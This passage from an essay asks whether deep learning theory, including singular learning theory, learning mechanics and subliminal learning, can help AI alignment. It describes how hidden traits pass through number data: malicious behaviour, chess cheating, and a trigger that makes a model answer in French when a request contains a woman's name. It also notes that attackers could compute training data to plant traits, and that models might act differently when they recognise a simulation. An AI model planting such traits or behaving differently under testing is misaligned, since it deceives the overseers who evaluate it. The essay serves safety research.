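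Seven cases cannot prove a cause. The difficulty of using the theory was also partly a consequence of its assumptions, since an exact learning curve was hard to use mainly because it required a teacher. Two explanations remain. The assumptions were unrealistic, which mattered where the answer depended on them, and experiments were easy to run. The lack of proofs and the decline of neural networks mainly affected which theory other theorists read. The physicists' aims had an earlier effect, leading most of them to choose problems whose solutions practitioners could not apply.

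## When could a theory of deep learning help alignment?

Engineers in the 1990s lost little by ignoring the physicists' theory, because they could usually find a good setting by trying a few. But developers cannot always use trial and error to find out how a model will behave in a situation that is new to it. The earlier cases suggest six criteria for a theory that could help them, though most have exceptions.

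### Six criteria and their exceptions

To help alignment, a theory should make assumptions that hold for the real model, or that developers can check on it. Error-correcting codes meet this criterion best, since the engineer makes the random connections that the theory assumes. Advice from a theory can still work when the assumptions are false. Centering helped the digit recognizers at Bell Labs although pixels are not independent, and μP often works although its assumptions fail soon after training starts. In both cases, a false assumption did little harm because users could quickly see whether the advice had worked. In alignment they may not be able to see whether it worked, so the assumptions matter more.

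Developers also have to be able to measure the quantities in the theory. They could not do this for the exact learning curves, which required a teacher, but the Bell Labs group could measure the constants of its curves. Some results need almost no measurement. In compressed sensing, for example, an engineer can calculate the threshold of the message-passing algorithm from the size of the problem. But such results concern parts of a system that engineers design directly, and a language model's values are not designed that way.

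Developers should be able to use a theory to choose which setting to change, or at least to make a decision. The forecast at Bell Labs showed that a three-week training run would be worthwhile, but it didn't suggest any change to the network. Similarly, a developer who could predict that a model would be dangerous could decide not to train it.

The theory should cover the training method that developers use. The theory of the binary perceptron, for example, described solutions that practical algorithms do not find. But Pérez Ortiz and colleagues predicted the error of networks trained by gradient descent from a calculation for randomly drawn weights. A theory of a different training method may therefore still be accurate, but someone has to check it against networks trained in the usual way.

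The theory should also predict the behavior we are worried about, not just the average loss. In NetTalk, weight decay clearly lowered the squared error but reduced the share of wrong sounds by less. Scaling laws predict a language model's loss much better than they predict any particular ability. Predicting the average loss would be enough if that loss could get close to zero. If every failure had a loss of at least 1 and the average were below one in a million, fewer than one case in a million could be a failure. But a language model's loss never gets close to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

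Finally, using the theory should be better than trial and error, as it was for error-correcting codes. Centering is an exception, because a theory can be a useful source of ideas even when experiments are easy to run.

### Rare failures and unsafe experiments

Rare failures matter more in alignment than in ordinary engineering. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one request out of a million. Even if each failure counts a hundred times as much as a typical error, the average error changes by only about 0.01%. But a service that answers 100 million requests a day would have a hundred of these failures every day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer has to run about three million random tests without seeing a failure.

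Three million tests may be feasible, but they are informative only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and an attacker does not pick requests at random. VC theory does not solve this problem either. It is a worst-case theory in the sense that its bounds hold even for the worst distribution of inputs, but they limit the average error over that distribution, not the error on the worst input.

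Engineers who design error-correcting codes also care about rare failures. In some irregular codes, the few errors that remain at low noise have a different cause from the common ones, so the threshold calculation doesn't predict them. Similarly, a theory that explains most of a language model's mistakes could miss the most dangerous ones.

Some failures are also too dangerous to look for by trial. A developer cannot give a model control of a power grid to see whether it would misuse that control. A simulated grid is safer, but the model may behave differently if it can recognize the simulation. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why tests are not enough. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in new situations.

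Theory is more valuable when trial and error is unsafe, because developers can't rely on experiments instead. It is also harder to trust, because they can't test its predictions directly. Physicists could confirm the predicted capacity of a Hopfield network by storing patterns in a simulated one until recall failed, but nobody can run the equivalent test for an AI taking over a power grid. Developers would have to test a theory of dangerous behavior on harmless behavior that arises in the same way, then judge whether the dangerous behavior is similar enough for the theory to apply.

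### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory has the closest connection to alignment research of any current theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Like Gardner's calculation, it compares volumes of weight settings.

Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ measures how quickly that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. With one weight w and a loss of w², w must lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, w must lie between −ε^¼ and ε^¼, so λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect, such as the output weight of a rectified linear unit that never switches on, adds nothing to λ. An ordinary statistical model with d weights has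 λ = d/2, but a neural network with d weights can have a much lower value. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that its weights do not have to be set very precisely.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every weight setting according to how well it fits the data. With n examples, the logarithm of the probability of the region around a solution is, up to a constant and smaller terms,

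−nL − λ ln n,

where L is the solution's loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one but a λ that is lower by 50. The learner then prefers the simple solution as long as n/ln n is below 50/0.01 = 5,000, or up to about 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 10,000 examples the simple solution is about e³⁶⁰ times as probable as the complex one, and at 100,000 it is less probable by a factor of about e⁴²⁴. The binary perceptron's error drops suddenly for a similar reason.

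Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that correct training data may not be enough to align a model. Most alignment methods work by changing that data, whether developers fine-tune a model on good examples, train it on human preferences, or have it follow written principles. Even if developers get the data exactly right, so that the intended behavior has the lowest possible loss, training on limited data could still produce a simpler behavior that obeys the principles in most cases but not all. Developers would then also need to know which simpler behaviors the data allow.

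They cite experiments by Liam Carroll and colleagues as evidence that real training can work this way. In these experiments, small transformers learned to solve regression problems given in the prompt. Gradient descent first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorized the training problems, which is the order the theory predicts. But the simple solution here was also the one most people would want. The aligned behavior of a language model could be simpler or more complex than the alternatives, and nobody has yet measured λ for both.

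Researchers estimate λ in a trained network by making many small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of the research organization Timaeus described a related measurement, the susceptibility, which is how much some property of the model changes when the training data change slightly, for instance to include a little more computer code. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, susceptibilities separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common word combinations. Similar measurements on an image classifier recovered groups such as snakes, birds and aquatic mammals.

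In early 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet used susceptibilities to choose training data. By giving some examples more weight, they sped up or delayed the formation of the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a small language model. In a bracket-matching task that several algorithms solve perfectly on the training data, they also influenced which algorithm the network learned. This kind of engineering control is relevant to alignment because the training loss could not distinguish the algorithms. The networks were tiny, though, and the researchers already knew which algorithms to look for.

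### Steam engines and the gap to gradient descent

Hoogland expects that AI will eventually need a deeper theory, as steam engines did. Engineers had improved steam engines by tinkering and were pushing them to higher pressures without understanding heat. In 1817 a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich, killing ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Thermodynamics followed within decades and explained what the engineers had observed. Hoogland compares today's tests for dangerous abilities in AI to the pressure tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that nobody could run a nuclear power plant safely without nuclear physics.

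The comparison with nuclear power is stronger than the one with steam. The committee's remedies came before thermodynamics and did not require it, so the history of steam is also a good argument for valves and tests. Engineers could also examine burst boilers and build better ones. Anyone who fears an unrecoverable AI failure has more reason to want a theory in advance, but the history of steam engines gives them less reason to expect one in time.

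A more technical objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Hoogland acknowledged this gap, and his approach is to make predictions for the Bayesian learner and test them on networks trained by gradient descent. Substituting a Bayesian learner for the actual training algorithm failed for the binary perceptron but succeeded for the two-layer networks of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, so these earlier cases do not settle whether his approach will work.

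Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that singular learning theory (SLT) may be wrong about large networks even if they learn in a Bayesian way. Its theorems assume a fixed number of weights as the number of examples goes to infinity. Physicists of the 1990s let both numbers grow together, which is closer to practice.

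Small changes to the loss can also make the theorem's value of λ misleading. Adding 0.001w² to a loss of w⁴ raises that value from ¼ to ½, because the added term dominates very close to zero. But a learner with fewer than a few hundred thousand examples has too little data to distinguish the two losses, and behaves as if λ were still ¼. A measured λ can be useful here because it reflects how the learner behaves at that sample size.

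Vaintrob's main example is a large matrix that a network has to learn as the product of two smaller ones. The theorem would work well if the matrix had a few large singular values and the rest were zero. In real networks, most of the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as 1/i^0.3 to 1/i^0.5 for the i-th largest. With no gap between large and small, the theory gets even the general form of the free energy wrong. Vaintrob is still enthusiastic about the experiments, which he thinks measure real properties of learning whether or not the singularities explain them.

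A defender of the theory replied to similar criticism in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The defender wrote that scientists often use such approximations successfully outside the range where they have proofs, and that only experiments can show when this works. This is fair, and the Bell Labs learning curves are an example. But the Bell Labs engineers could check their extrapolation by training the network on all the data. To use λ for alignment, developers would first have to show that it predicts some behavior they care about in models of realistic size.

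### Learning mechanics and the audit problem

Simon and colleagues predicted in April 2026 that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". They hope it will provide rigorous foundations for safety work. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI, and will find it hard to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identified the important variables would help. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network uses.

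Learning mechanics easily meets the measurability criterion. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They see complexity as the obstacle, so they look for laws about averages over the whole network and prefer accurate predictions of typical behavior to guarantees about the worst case.

Lawrence Chan objected in *Quick Paper Review* that this approach offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, and so cannot be used to audit one. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model has a hidden loyalty to its developer. A theory of average loss cannot distinguish a model with this loyalty from one without it if both have the same loss throughout training.

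Simon and colleagues see learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks and interpretability as the biology. One of Chan's readers offered a comparison that fits the problem better. Almost any gas obeys the same simple laws, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on its own flaws. Dangerous behavior may likewise depend on the details of a particular network. The reader concluded that researchers need a theory of data. Chan saw no reason to expect more from such a theory and pointed instead to toy models of how networks store many features in few neurons. This simpler work had led to interpretability tools that at least one leading laboratory uses in production.

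Chan is right about audits, but developers also make decisions before there is a model to audit. They choose the training data, the starting weights and the order of training. If a theory showed that a certain way of training tends to produce an unwanted trait, developers could avoid training that way without understanding the resulting network.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect that requires a decision of this kind. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and used the rest to train a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They also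 trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it broadly malicious. Training on that teacher's numbers made some students give malicious answers too.

This matters to developers because they often train models on text that other models wrote. If the model that wrote the text has a bad trait, developers might hope to remove the trait by filtering the text.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that shows why filtering can fail. The teacher and the student start from the same weights. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's training loss at those weights. One small training step then changes the teacher's weights by −εg. For any input, let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change with its weights, so the teacher's outputs change by −εJg. The student now takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights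 change by −ηεJᵀJg, where η is its learning rate. To first order, this changes the student's loss on the teacher's task by

g · (−ηεJᵀJg) = −ηε |Jg|².

This cannot be positive, because |Jg|² is a square. So training on any input where the teacher's outputs changed makes the student better at the teacher's task, and training on any other input makes it no worse.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's training lowers them by 0.03 and 0.01. On an unrelated input, the output is the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output falls by 0.02. The student can match this by lowering its first weight by 0.01 and raising its second by 0.01. Its second weight has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the teacher's task depends three times as strongly on the first weight, so the student still improves on that task.

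If the student starts from different weights, its J and g are different, so the change is no longer a square and can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another company. They also trained a network with some extra, unused outputs to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student to copy only the extra outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the network recognized more than half of new digits, although it had never trained on images of digits.

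The theorem covers a single small step. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes longer training and finds that part of the change still has the helpful sign, while other terms can interfere. The calculation also explains why the digit student learns more with more extra outputs, and why noise works better than real images. Noise activates all parts of the network, while real images activate only some of them.

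### Testing the shared-weights condition

Preferences for owls are harmless, so researchers can test the theory on them and then move to traits that resemble dangerous ones. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with teachers and students that came from the same base model. One teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on the teacher's numbers, answered 23.5% of such requests in French, but none that contained a man's name. A tester who never tried a woman's name would have missed the behavior. Another teacher cheated whenever it played against a chess program. After training on its numbers, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

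The amount of transfer varied greatly with the setup. In a third experiment, the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word explained 38% of the variance in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. Students trained only on the words explained none of it. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so developers cannot use it to calculate whether a given data set is safe.

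Researchers also disagreed about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small added set. The effect also depended on the instructions accompanying each request. One student preferred wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% with none. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must share their starting weights, because only then does the student link the same patterns in the numbers to the same preference.

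Tang, Anand and Paulo contradicted both claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They found transfer when they trained all the weights, and between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design. Transfer through number sequences was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

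But the difference largely vanished when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those pairs, the teacher had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. Developers increasingly train models this way, so the results with probabilities may matter more in practice.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees a direction only when the starting weights are the same. Nobody had proved that different weights prevent transfer, yet a natural precaution after the 2025 paper, taking training data from a different base model, relied on that assumption. It is safer to record which model produced each piece of training data and to avoid data from any model that developers suspect of misalignment, however harmless the text looks. Filtering by meaning is not enough.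 When Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, these still passed on 40–92% of the preference in some small models.

This precaution meets most of the criteria. Developers can check which weights a teacher started from, they control which data they use, and the theorem applies to dangerous traits as well as harmless ones. The theorem also suggests a risk that someone inspecting the text would miss. But even good records of where the data came from would have revealed nothing suspicious in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), where the training data were truly random numbers and there was no teacher. Long and Paulo calculated, to first order, how much training on each number would push a model toward naming a particular animal as its favorite. They then left the unhelpful numbers out of the training loss, and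 the model's favorite animal changed.

The experiment is preliminary, but it comes close to full engineering control because the calculation uses measurements of the actual model and specifies which data to leave out. The best numbers varied between models, even when only the random seed differed, so a general table of dangerous numbers would not work. Developers could use such calculations to find training data that would give a model an unwanted trait, and attackers could use them to create such data.

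### Was calculation the bottleneck?

AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. If theory was of little use because the calculations were too hard, AI could soon make it much more useful.

In most of the earlier cases, the calculations did not hold engineers back. The complete proof of the binary perceptron's capacity did not make the number any more useful. The exact learning curves required a teacher, meaning a known rule that generates the labels, and better mathematics could not have supplied one. By 1990 physicists had Opper's curve and the equations behind approximate message passing, but they did not turn them into advice or algorithms. An AI system that could only calculate would not have helped in any of these cases.

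Calculation was an obstacle for multilayer networks that see the same examples repeatedly. Physicists had equations for simple cases but could not extend them to deep networks. AI could plausibly make progress on these calculations, and could also test thousands of simple models of text or images to find ones that predict how real networks behave. This would help with a problem Simon and colleagues emphasize, that real data have resisted simple description. Computer-checked proofs would also remove the old doubts about whether a replica calculation is correct.

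AI makes experiments less work as well. Long and Paulo had Claude, Anthropic's model, write their code and run their experiments. This reduces the advantage of theory where trial and error is safe. When trial and error is unsafe, someone still has to find a harmless behavior that resembles the dangerous one closely enough to test a theory on.

Simon and colleagues argue that theory will remain worthwhile because it may help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. Chan found this their weakest reply to critics, largely because he doubts that the present theory is useful. If an AI system produced a theorem showing that a training method never leads to deception, a proof checker could confirm the derivation. People would still have to decide whether the theorem's definition of deception covers the behavior they fear and whether its assumptions hold for the model they plan to release.
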